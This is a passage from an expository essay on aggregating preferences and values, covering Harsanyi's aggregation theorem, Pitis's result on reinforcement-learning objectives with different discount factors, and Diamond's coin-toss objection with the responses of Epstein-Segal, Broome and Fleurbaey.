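| R | 10, 13 | 1, 10 | 10.6, 8.2 |
| S: R after a transfer to person 2 | 6, 12 | 5, 11 | 7.2, 9.8 |

The egalitarian ranks Q above P and S above R, but both people prefer P to S and R to Q, so these rankings form a cycle. This happens because each transfer consists mostly of the good that matters more to the giver than to the recipient. The conflict cannot arise with only two people and a fixed total of each good, but it can with three or more people.

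### Ways out

Fleurbaey would keep people's own trade-offs and apply dominance only to a narrow set of bundles. One way to do this is to choose a reference mix of goods and ask how much of that mix each person would find as good as what they have. Suppose the mix is equal parts health and education. In allocation 1, person 1 finds (7, 2) as good as (6, 6), and person 2 finds (2, 7) as good as (6, 6), so they are equally well off. This comparison uses only each person's own ranking of bundles and needs no common scale of satisfaction. Dominance still applies when two people both have goods in the reference mix, so the one with more of both goods is better off.

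The choice of mix affects the result. With a mix of two parts health to one part education, person 1 finds (7, 2) as good as about (6.7, 3.3), while person 2 finds (2, 7) as good as (10, 5), so person 2 is now much better off. Fleurbaey regards this choice as a question of fairness, in line with Rawls's remark that comparing bundles is "a moral and practical problem". The overall judgments in a score table already involve such a choice, with equal scores as the reference mix. Each person's weights sum to one, so an overall judgment of 6 means that the person finds the option as good as one that scores 6 on every value.

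Fleurbaey and Trannoy apply a similar idea to whole allocations. They fix the proportions of the goods and consider efficient allocations in which no one has more of every good than another person. They value an allocation by the largest total stock, in those proportions, that could be divided this way without anyone preferring their new share to what they have now. This ranking respects the Pareto principle, but it no longer counts every transfer from a person with more of every good as an improvement.

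They also identify cases in which one can set preferences aside. Sometimes there is no reliable information about people's preferences, as with postgraduate education in countries that have no market for it. In other cases, using the information seems wrong. For example, a black market in kidneys shows how much money poor people would accept for a kidney, but few would want to base a judgment of social welfare on that.

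Pattanaik and Xu describe two options for researchers. One is to keep each person's own evaluation and decide, as an ethical matter, how much each person's numbers should count, in which case dominance may fail. The other is to use one formula for everyone, which restores dominance. The formula could come from unanimous agreement, though that is unlikely in any large society, from a vote, or from the researcher's own values, offered as a contribution to public debate. Pattanaik and Xu use a single formula in the rest of their work. For the two people above, a formula with equal weights would give each of them 4.5 in allocation 1 and 5.5 in allocation 2, so allocation 2 would rank higher even though both of them consider it worse.

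## Harsanyi's theorem and the weighted sum

Using one formula for everyone can mean giving up the Pareto principle. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that if a group keeps the principle and also treats chance in the standard way, its utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

### The premises

The theorem is about lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Everyone has to use the same probabilities, since the premises can conflict when people's beliefs differ. There are three premises:

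1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
2. The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. (This is called Pareto indifference.)

A person ranks lotteries by expected utility exactly when their preferences satisfy four axioms. They can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and the comparisons are transitive. If one lottery is better than another, mixing each of them with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better (independence). If one lottery is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some mixture of the first and third is better than the second and another is worse (continuity).

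*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) shows how to get numbers from such a ranking. If someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, we can give a banana a utility of 1 and a coconut a utility of 0. If this person is indifferent between a strawberry and a 70% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), a strawberry has a utility of 0.7. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so we can multiply all of a person's utilities by a positive number and add a constant without changing the ranking they represent.

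If $v_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $V$ is the group's, the three premises imply that there are numbers $a_i$ and $b$ such that

$$V = \sum_i a_i v_i + b.$$

Pareto indifference alone allows a negative weight, so the group could rank an option lower because one member prefers it. Requiring the group to prefer one lottery to another whenever someone does and nobody has the opposite preference removes the need for negative weights. The weights are unique only if no person's utility is a weighted sum of other people's, plus a constant. If two members have the same utility function, for example, only the total of their weights matters.

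### Why the group has to add

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also give a short proof for two people. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. An apple has utility $a$ for Ann, and a strawberry has utility $s$ for Bob. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Consider two coin flips:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
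| Flip 2 | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

1. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both flips, so she is indifferent. Bob is indifferent for the same reason, so the group must be indifferent too.
2. The group ranks lotteries by expected utility, so the two outcomes of flip 1 have the same total utility as the two outcomes of flip 2. Two coconuts have a utility of 0. The group's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry therefore equals its utility for "apple and coconut" plus its utility for "coconut and strawberry".
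3. Ann finds an apple as good as a chance $a$ of a banana. If Bob gets a coconut either way, the group must agree. So "apple and coconut" has utility $a \cdot w$, where $w$ is the group's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut.
4. By the same reasoning, "coconut and strawberry" has utility $s \cdot v$, where $v$ is the group's utility for giving Bob a banana and Ann a coconut.

The total is $wa + vs$, a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

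The first step is the most contentious. It lets the group consider each person's chances but not how their outcomes are connected. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes might prefer flip 1, because Ann and Bob then either both get what they like or both miss out. The economist Peter Diamond, who was concerned with fair chances, rejected the second premise instead.

### Weights and scales

The proof doesn't determine $w$ and $v$, except that they sum to one because two bananas have a utility of 1. To set them, someone has to judge how good it is to give Ann the best fruit and Bob the worst. The premises permit a weight of 0.99 for Ann.

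The weights on people, like the weights on values, depend on the scales they multiply. Choosing suitable scales can make every weight equal to 1, but this doesn't make the group impartial, because the unequal treatment is then in the scales.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, add axioms that determine the weights. They require the group to treat people anonymously, and they consider two restrictions that Arrow imposed. The first makes preferences about options outside the menu irrelevant. The second requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when other options leave the menu. The two restrictions are inconsistent with the rest of their axioms, so they relax one at a time. Relaxing the second leads to a rule that gives each person's worst option on the menu a 0 and their best a 1, then adds the scores across people. Relaxing the first leads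 to the same rule, but with each person's worst and best taken from all possible alternatives.

The choice between these scales can change which option wins. In an example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce, four children get 1,001 toys under option X and 1,000 under option Y, while a fifth child dies under X and is cured under Y. If the menu contains only X and Y, scaling over the menu makes the difference between them worth one point for each child, so X wins by 4 to 1, as it would in a majority vote. Scaling over all possible alternatives, including those in which one of the other children dies, makes the extra toy worth almost nothing, so Y wins. But somebody then has to decide which alternatives count as possible, and adding one that is terrible for a single person reduces that person's influence on every other choice.

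Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, choose a scale because it ensures that a transfer from a rich population to a poor one raises welfare, and that populations with more risk-averse people have lower welfare. Such proposals are reasonable ways to complete Harsanyi's theorem, but they need ethical premises that the theorem does not contain.

### A sum of what?

Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham added up well-being, whereas Harsanyi added up numbers derived from choices between gambles. Sen objected that these numbers may differ from well-being, and that the theorem therefore yields "only linearity". The economist John Weymark added that even the linearity depends on how one chooses to represent preferences. Applying any increasing function to a person's utilities leaves that person's ranking of lotteries unchanged, but the group's ranking will then usually no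 longer look like a weighted sum.

Suppose we could measure well-being from 0 to 100, and Ann and Bob were each cautious enough to be indifferent between 25 for sure and a coin flip between 0 and 100. These choices fit a utility equal to the square root of well-being, since 25 then has a utility of 5, halfway between the utilities of 0 and 100, which are 0 and 10. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 10 whether both people have 25 or one has 100 and the other has 0. Bentham would prefer the second outcome, because total well-being is 100 instead of 50.

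Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply using Sen's independent notion of well-being. They start with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. If people's well-being can vary independently, then each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is a straight-line function of their well-being.

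The example above shows why. The utilitarian ranks both (100, 0) and (0, 100) above (25, 25). By Harsanyi's theorem, any extension of this ranking to lotteries must be a weighted sum of the square roots, with weight $a$ for Ann and $b$ for Bob. Ranking (100, 0) above (25, 25) requires $10a > 5a + 5b$, so Ann's weight must be larger than Bob's. But ranking (0, 100) above (25, 25) requires Bob's to be larger, so no extension exists, and the assumptions cannot all hold when people are cautious in this way. The general proof resembles the earlier argument about columns. Two sums over the same people can rank all outcomes alike only if each person's term in one sum is a straight-line function of their term in the other. Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being, although the weights may be unequal.

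This answers the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but it doesn't force a utilitarian to accept the theorem's premises. Someone confident that Ann and Bob are cautious about well-being itself could keep Bentham's sum and reject either the Pareto principle for lotteries or expected utility for the group. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that both premises are open to serious objections.

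In another response to Sen, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks what could make it true that one gain in well-being is three times as large as another. Greaves tentatively concludes that, before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to one precise scale. If so, Harsanyi was free to choose the scale derived from preferences between gambles, and the dispute is mostly about the meaning of a word. Greaves accepts the separate criticism that the theorem supports only a *weighted* sum.

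For score tables, the distinction matters whatever "well-being" means, because people's ratings already exist as separate numbers. A person who rates an option 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 has not said whether they would trade it for a coin flip between an option they rate 0 and one they rate 10. Unless they would be indifferent between the option and the coin flip, their ratings are not the utilities summed in Harsanyi's theorem.

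### A people-first theorem

Suppose that people's overall judgments pass this test. The Pareto premise concerns each person's ranking with all values taken into account, so the theorem starts with the rows of the score table. If each overall judgment is a weighted sum of scores, one can still regroup the result by value, but each score $s_{ik}$ then has the weight $a_i w_{ik}$, which depends on both the person and the value. This is the earlier method of giving people more say on the values they care about. Averaging every column with the same shares gives different weights, and the theorem supports it only if everyone has the same value weights.

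Values-first averaging satisfies the premises about expected utility if a lottery's score on each value is the probability-weighted average of its possible scores, because the values-first total is then an expected utility. It fails only the Pareto premise. For example, both people who judged response A gave it 6.8 overall, so they would be indifferent between A and an option that scores 6.8 in every cell, but the pooled totals are 5 for A and 6.8 for the other option.

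A group might tolerate small violations of the Pareto principle. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, supposes that whenever everyone finds one option at least as good as another, the group's utility for the first is at most $\epsilon$ below its utility for the second. The group's utility is then always within $\epsilon/2$ of some weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. With continuous utilities and a suitably bounded set of options, the distance to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation.

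This makes it possible to say how far values-first averaging departs from Harsanyi's sum. If scores can take any value from 0 to 10, the largest violation for the two people in the example looks like this:

| | Option X (frankness, warmth) | Option Y (frankness, warmth) |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (weights 0.8, 0.2) | 2.5, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Person 2 (weights 0.2, 0.8) | 0, 2.5 | 10, 0 |
| Values-first total | 1.25 | 5 |

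Both people rate both options 2 overall, yet the pooled totals differ by 3.75. Any weighted sum of their overall judgments scores the two options equally, so it must differ from the values-first total by at least 1.875 points for at least one of them. The two calculations stay closer when people's value weights are similar. If the weights were 0.55 and 0.45, the largest gap between the pooled totals of options that both people rate equally would be about 0.91, and the weighted sum would differ from the values-first total by about 0.45.

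People may also be unsure of their own value weights. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, give each person a set of utility functions. A person judges one option at least as good as another only if all their functions rank it that way, and otherwise reserves judgment. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon showed in 2015 that under the ordinary Pareto principle, each of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum of functions drawn from its members' sets. But the group may ignore some combinations of members' functions, and so be more decisive than any member.

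Kurata and Nakamura prevent this by adding the principle that if no member finds A at least as good as B, the group must not either. If there are two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way under all their functions, this is equivalent to requiring that *every* combination of members' functions have a matching weighted sum among the group's functions.

Suppose person 1's weight for frankness and person 2's weight for warmth could each be anything from 0.7 to 0.9. Each person prefers B by 0.4 at a weight of 0.7, and A by 1.2 at 0.9. Both reserve judgment, so under the new principle the group must too. Values-first averaging still picks B, because B has the higher pooled score on both values. The new principle preserves the uncertainty about weights that the pooled scores leave out, but a group that has to choose still needs another way to decide.

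### Values in place of people

The proof does not require the theorem's "individuals" to be people, so they can be one person's values. Suppose the ranking of lotteries under each value and the person's overall ranking all follow expected utility, and the person is indifferent between two lotteries whenever they are tied under every value. Then the person's overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities under each value. This would justify the formula for $u_i$ that people-first aggregation usually begins with.

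Schwarz argues in the essay *Harsanyi's trick* that such a derivation assumes far too much. In the essay's example, a traveler cares only about how far away a holiday is and how long it lasts, each measured from 0 to 1, where 1 means 10,000 kilometers or one month. The traveler likes a month at home as much as a 10,000-kilometer trip with an immediate return, and prefers either to no holiday. Schwarz then adds lotteries between holidays, evaluates them by expected utility, and defines a lottery's remoteness and duration as the averages over its possible outcomes. If the traveler's utility for any holiday or lottery depends only on these two numbers, it must equal remoteness plus duration.

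This can't be right, because one could just as well measure remoteness by the logarithm of the distance, and the traveler's utility can't be a simple sum on both scales. The mistake is to treat the averages as a harmless definition. They imply that a coin flip between a month away and no time away is exactly as good as two weeks away. That rules out extra days becoming less valuable as a holiday gets longer, as well as any interaction between distance and duration.

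Schwarz thinks that applying the theorem to people involves the same trick. An important difference is that Ann can choose between gambles, and her choices determine the scale on which her utility is measured. Remoteness and frankness have no attitude to risk, so it is unclear what it means for frankness to "favor" one lottery over another.

One answer is to use the person's own choices between gambles that affect only frankness while warmth stays fixed. We can then test the Pareto premise. Suppose the person is choosing between two coin flips. The first leads to a response that is both frank and warm, or to one that is neither. The second leads to a response that is frank but cold, or to one that is warm but evasive. Both flips give a 50% chance of frankness and a 50% chance of warmth, so the premise requires the person to be indifferent. But it doesn't seem irrational to prefer the second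 flip because it guarantees at least one good quality, or the first because frankness without warmth is cruel.

The principle "if all values favor A, choose A" is much easier to defend when chance is absent. If A is better than B on every value a person cares about, it is hard to see what could count in B's favor, unless the values interact. However, without chance the principle is weaker. It implies only that an option with better scores is better overall, which doesn't make the overall ranking a sum of the scores. Debreu's theorem gives a sum without using lotteries, but it requires every set of values to be separable, and each term can be a nonlinear function of its score.

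If a group's members are not indifferent between the coin flips, their utilities are not sums over values. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility is still a weighted sum of the members' utilities, but that sum can't be regrouped into one total for each value.

Another answer is to replace values with something that can rank gambles, such as ethical theories. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni 2023) gives moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which ethical theory is correct, as one reason for interest in the theorem. An ethical theory can include rules for choosing under risk, and it would be odd to choose option B over option A if every theory one finds credible ranks A higher. But a complete ethical theory is more like a person's overall judgment than one value among several.

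A group could also apply the theorem to its pooled values, with the rule that the group must choose an option if it scores higher on every pooled value. In the original example, B scores higher on both pooled values but both people prefer A, so this rule contradicts the Pareto principle for people. The theorem works with either rule, so it can't settle which one to adopt. The usual reason for adopting the rule about people is that people have interests and a claim to be heard, whereas a pooled frankness score need not match anybody's judgment. This reason is weaker for the organizations that Forman and Peniwati describe, whose members have agreed to set their own preferences aside.

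### Objectives that discount the future differently

Harsanyi's theorem also has consequences for AI systems that act over time. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that bring it a high total reward, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor. The reward is usually *Markovian*, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened before. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) proves that a Markovian reward cannot consistently combine objectives with different discount factors, whether the objectives belong to different people or to one person.

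In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play brings a reward of 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value. Work brings a reward of 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day. Adding the two objectives gives these totals:

| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
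| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis's impossibility theorem uses four axioms:

1. Each objective ranks prospects by expected utility, and so does the combined ranking.
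2. All these rankings are dynamically consistent: today's ranking of plans for tomorrow is the one that will hold tomorrow.
3. If all objectives are indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined ranking.
4. The method works for any set of objectives that satisfy the first two axioms, and every objective can affect the result.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the first and third axioms imply that the combined value is a weighted sum, with the same weights in every state. The first two axioms imply that, for each objective and for the combination, the value of a plan is its immediate reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows.

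Take two plans that start with the same action, where objective 1 assigns the same value to what follows in both plans but objective 2 does not. The immediate rewards cancel. If we discount each objective first and then combine them, the difference between the plans is objective 2's weight, times its discount factor, times the later difference in its value. If we combine first and then discount, the combined discount factor replaces objective 2's. The two results must be equal, so the combined factor equals objective 2's. With the roles reversed, it also equals objective 1's, which is impossible if the two objectives have different factors. Combining across objectives and then across time therefore agrees with the reverse order only when all objectives share a discount factor, as in Mongin and Pivato's stronger theorem.

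Pitis fixes this by letting the weights depend on history. After each step, the method multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Always working is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent sticks to its plan. It needs to remember only one extra number per objective, and if these numbers are part of the state, the reward is Markovian again. The axioms don't determine the combined discount factor, and Pitis calls its choice a normative question.

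Under this remedy, impatient objectives lose their influence quickly. After ten days, play's weight is only about 0.3% of work's. The first day's preferences then govern all later days. That may be fine for somebody trying to stop procrastinating, but it is a poor way to treat future generations, because their own preferences would count for nothing.

Pitis therefore proposes "historical discounting", which blends the inherited weights with the current ones at every step. A number $\eta$ between 0 and 1 sets the share of the inherited weights. In a variant of the example, the agent gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. With $\eta = 1$, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the first day's preferences. With $\eta = 0.9$, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every ten days, which is worth 3.105 by those preferences. Giving up full consistency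 lowers the value by about 3% here, but it lets later preferences affect what the agent does.

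## Diamond's objection: fairness and chance

Harsanyi's second premise is that the group, like each of its members, ranks lotteries by expected utility. In 1967 Peter Diamond challenged it with an example that Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, take as their starting point. A government has one indivisible good, say a donated kidney, and two people with equal claims to it. It can give the kidney to person 1, or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Receiving the kidney has a utility of 1 for either person, and missing out has a utility of 0:

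| | Person 1's expected utility | Person 2's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to person 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Give it to person 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A weighted sum with equal weights ranks all three policies equally. Many people prefer the coin, because it gives person 2 what Diamond called a "fair shake". After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial shared this intuition, holding that drawing lots would have been the fairest way to choose the victims.

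Epstein and Segal mention other advantages of lotteries, such as leaving less room for corruption and prejudice. A utilitarian can count those as good consequences. But Diamond argues that the coin seems better even if the officials are honest and using it brings no other benefits.

### The premise that the coin violates

Person 1 prefers the certain gift and person 2 prefers the coin. Neither option is unanimously preferred, so the Pareto principle allows either.

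The preference for the coin violates independence, one of the four axioms behind the group's expected utility. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* illustrates the axiom with a game show. The host tosses a coin. On tails, you get the key to a locked box. On heads, a charity gives a million dollars to the schools of one of two counties, depending on which version of the game you play. If you don't care which county gets the money, you shouldn't care which version you play, whatever is in the box.

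Now suppose a coin flip has two versions. In both, tails gives the kidney to person 1. Heads gives it to person 1 in the first version, which is the certain gift, and to person 2 in the second, which is Diamond's coin. The group doesn't care which of the two people gets the kidney, so by independence it shouldn't care which version it plays. But here the shared outcome on tails does seem to matter, because a chance for person 2 on heads makes up for person 1's advantage on tails. Anyone who prefers Diamond's coin is treating its two outcomes as complements, which independence rules out on the ground that only one of them will happen.

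Dropping expected utility for the group does not necessarily allow the group to prefer the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, show that this preference also violates a weaker condition, State Dominance, which implies that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state of the world. Some well-known alternatives to expected utility keep State Dominance, so a group that ranks its options by them can't prefer the coin either.

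### Chance as a third direction

If the two sides of Diamond's coin replace values as the columns of a score table, the question is again which direction to combine first. Suppose the group judges by whoever is worst off. The table adds a second kind of coin, which gives kidneys to both people on heads and to neither on tails:

| | Heads | Tails | Ex ante: average over chance, then take the minimum | Ex post: take the minimum in each outcome, then average |
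|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain gift | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond's coin | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shared coin | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging across people gives 0.5 for every option, in either order. With the minimum, only the ex ante order ranks Diamond's coin above the gift. Only the ex post order ranks the shared coin above Diamond's coin, and this ranking violates Pareto indifference, because each person has an even chance under both coins. Diamond's example therefore also challenges egalitarians, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*. Egalitarians have to decide how much weight to give to equal prospects and how much to equal results.

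The conflict arises even though everyone agrees that the coin is fair. In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that the usual clash between ex ante and ex post evaluation disappears when people share the same probabilities. This holds for a group that maximizes expected utility, which by Harsanyi's theorem uses a weighted sum of people's utilities. Grant, Kajii and colleagues consider two broader families of rules, generalized utilitarian and ex post egalitarian, and find that only the utilitarian rules belong to both under certain richness assumptions.

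Ex ante equality has its own problem, because it can lead a group to approve a change that it is certain to regret. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, imagines a change in climate that will help one part of the world and harm another, when nobody knows which. Suppose everyone has 4 now, and afterward half will have 9 and half will have 1. Everyone's expected level rises to 5, so a group that takes each person's expectation first and then the minimum across people would approve the change. But the actual minimum will fall from 4 to 1, so the same group, judging outcomes by the worst-off, would consider either result a disaster.

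### The second toss

Suppose the coin lands heads and person 1 is about to receive the kidney. The group can hand it over or toss again. If it evaluates this choice afresh, handing it over scores 0 and another toss scores 0.5, as before. So the group tosses again, and by the same reasoning never stops. Anyone who defends the coin toss needs to explain why one toss is enough.

Harsanyi avoided this problem by denying that the coin had any merit. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) calls the rationality postulates behind expected utility inescapable for policy decisions. Segal also reports Harsanyi's reply that a lottery does not produce an equal allocation, because one person still ends up with the good and the other without it.

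Harsanyi also argues, in *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (1975), that even if chance were valuable, life already supplies plenty of it. Epstein and Segal quote him asking why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". One could say, for instance, that a rule of drafting people with green eyes gives everyone an equal chance, before birth, of being drafted. But an official who knows who has green eyes can pick the trait to suit a friend, which is much harder to do with a fair coin. The biological lottery also looks fair only from the standpoint of people who don't yet have any traits, and it is unclear who those people are.

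### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome proposed a way to favor the coin and keep expected utility. If it is bad for person 2 to miss out without having had a chance, the description of the outcome should include this. Suppose the unfairness lowers person 2's utility by 0.2. Giving the kidney to person 1 for certain then yields utilities of 1 and −0.2, which sum to 0.8, while the sum for the coin is still 1. The outcomes "person 1 gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "person 1 gets the kidney without one" are now different, so preferring the coin violates neither independence nor State Dominance.

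This also solves the problem of the second toss. Once person 2 has had a fair chance, giving the kidney to person 1 is not unfair, so the sum is 1 whether the group stops or tosses again.

The proposal treats fairness as one good among others. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if that is nothing. Throwing the kidney away would therefore be perfectly fair, and the reason against it is the lost benefit.

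A common worry is that redescribing outcomes makes the theorem empty. If any difference can go into the description of an outcome, no pattern of choices violates independence. Somebody who prefers the coin only on Tuesdays, for example, could count "on a Tuesday" as part of the outcome. "The group must add" then means little, because a defender can answer any objection to adding by changing what gets added.

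Fleurbaey's distinction helps limit what counts toward a person's utility. Having had a chance is a fact about one person, so it can reasonably count. A dislike of inequality concerns how people compare with one another, and Fleurbaey wants it written explicitly into the group's formula. On this view, Broome's proposal covers fair chances but not every egalitarian concern. Someone still has to decide whether the unfairness lowers utility by 0.2 or 0.02, because the theorem doesn't determine the amount.

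Richer descriptions of outcomes also create a technical problem. Harsanyi's proof assumes that any outcome can have any probability, including certainty. But "person 2 misses out after a fair toss" can't be certain, because if person 2 were certain to miss out, there would have been no fair toss. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses the related difficulty that standard theories require people to rank impossible gambles, such as one where a coin determines tomorrow's weather. He proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem in a theory that avoids artificial gambles, but the proof needs much stricter assumptions. Richer descriptions can therefore save the weighted sum from Diamond's example, but they weaken Harsanyi's argument for it.

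### An alternative to the weighted sum

Epstein and Segal keep the Pareto principle and expected utility for individuals, and give up independence for the group. They replace it with two conditions on any pair of lotteries that the group finds equally good:

1. **Mixture symmetry:** swapping the probabilities of the two lotteries makes no difference. In Diamond's example, a coin that favors person 1 by 2 to 1 is as good as one that favors person 2 by 2 to 1.
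2. **Randomization preference:** if one person prefers the first lottery and another prefers the second, an even chance of each is better than either.

Together with continuity and the Pareto principle, these conditions hold exactly when a quadratic function of people's expected utilities can represent the group's ranking. The function must also increase with each person's utility and favor mixtures. One example for two people is

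$$W = a\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2) + 2u_1u_2, \qquad 0 \le a < 1.$$

At $a = 1$ this would be the square of the sum, which ranks options the same way the sum does. Lower values of $a$ penalize inequality in expected utility more. With $a = 0.5$, the certain gift scores 0.5, a coin weighted 2 to 1 scores 0.72 whichever person it favors, and a fair coin scores 0.75. The function uses only expected utilities, so it ignores unequal results and gives the shared coin 0.75 as well.

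The group stops after one toss because it takes the past into account. Before the first toss, person 2 had an even chance of getting the kidney, and tossing again only after heads would raise that to three in four. That plan as a whole scores 0.69, less than the 0.75 for keeping to the result, so the group gives the kidney to the winner. In effect, the person who lost a fair lottery has less weight in later decisions than the person who won it. Pitis's remedy for objectives with different discount factors also made the weights depend on history.

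Epstein and Segal give a fuller example. Two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. The group maximizes the product of expected utilities, so its best plan is to toss a coin for health and give each person one unit of money. This plan gives each person an expected utility of 7. Suppose person 1 wins the toss. If the group then maximizes the product again, it will give all the money to person 2, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. Both people would have opposed this before the toss, because a plan that gives the loser all the money has an expected utility of only 6.5 for each. If the group instead updates its weights after the toss, it follows the original plan and gives each person one unit of money.

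The loser might still think a fair group would offer some consolation. The disagreement is about whether an equal chance fulfills the group's duty to the loser or whether the loser's condition still matters.

A further difficulty is that the result can depend on the model's starting point, which Epstein and Segal deliberately leave open. Suppose surgeons could transplant organs without risk or cost, and one person's kidney fails. The state could accept this or hold a lottery that might force a healthy person to swap. Epstein and Segal say that, viewed from before the failure, people have already faced one lottery, so another makes things worse. But if the group starts with equal weights after the failure, the same formula favors the state's lottery.

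The coin's appeal could also come from how individuals value chances. Under expected utility, a half chance of a kidney is worth exactly half a kidney. If it were worth 0.6 to each person, the coin would total 1.2, more than the 1 from giving the kidney to one person for certain. Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory of this kind, in which people can value chances as goods in themselves. But if people dislike risk, a half chance is worth less than half a kidney. In one of their calculations it is worth only 0.25, so the coin totals 0.5 and the certain gift ranks higher. A group that follows individuals' evaluations will then choose the coin only if its dislike of inequality outweighs their dislike of risk.

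### Fleurbaey's case for judging outcomes first

Fleurbaey asks us to imagine an omniscient adviser who ranks final outcomes as the group does and already knows how the coin will land. If the adviser would recommend the same option however it lands, the group can work out the recommendation without hearing it and should follow it.

The argument is especially strong when holding the lottery reduces the benefit of the operation. Suppose the lottery delays the operation and lowers the benefit from 1 to 0.9. Under the quadratic rule with $a = 0.5$, the certain gift scores 0.5 and either result of the lottery, taken alone, scores about 0.41, so the adviser would recommend the gift however the coin lands. But the lottery as a whole scores 0.61, so the group chooses it.

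A defender of the coin can reply that a result is better if it follows a fair toss. Fleurbaey accepts this but says the utilities then leave out relevant information. If they included it, Diamond's criticism would no longer apply. He also finds it reasonable to be indifferent between a lottery that Ann has already won and one still to come, which leaves no reason for a second toss.

Ex post evaluation still needs a formula. One possibility is to transform each person's utility with a curve such as the square root, add the results and average over chance. But this formula can go against everyone's preferences even when there is no inequality. Suppose two people can each have a utility of 4 for certain, or share a coin flip that gives both of them 9 or both of them 0. Both prefer the flip because it gives each of them an expected utility of 4.5. The sum of square roots is 4 for the certain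 option and averages 3 for the flip, so the formula ranks the certain option higher.

Fleurbaey avoids this by undoing the transformation before averaging over chance. For each outcome, find the level that would be equally good if everyone had it:

$$e(u) = \varphi^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varphi(u_i)\Big).$$

The group then maximizes the expected value of $e$. With the square root, $e$ is the power mean with exponent 0.5. The flip scores 4.5 and the certain option scores 4, so the flip ranks higher, as the two people want. The gift and Diamond's coin both score 0.25, and the shared coin scores 0.5.

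The group must evaluate lotteries this way because each outcome can be replaced with its equal equivalent, which is just as good. Everyone then faces the same risk, so the group should follow their shared preference, which is to maximize the expected value. The drawback is that the group often can't evaluate a policy by looking only at the people it affects. Fleurbaey notes that decisions about future generations could depend on how well off people in the past were.

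Broome (1990) raises a more basic objection, that ex post evaluation needs a clear line between outcomes and prospects. A swim with friends may look like an outcome, but the swimmer might get a cramp and drown. Similarly, receiving a kidney is partly a gamble on whether the body accepts it. Broome suggests that complete possible worlds might serve as outcomes, but a group making a practical decision has to treat something less complete as an outcome.

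### A lottery between values

Suppose one person cares equally about frankness and warmth and has to choose between a response that scores 10 on frankness and 0 on warmth and one that scores the reverse. Choosing by coin flip gives an expected score of 5 on each value. By the same arithmetic as for the kidney, averaging over chance and then taking the lower score gives 5, while taking each response's lower score and then averaging gives 0.

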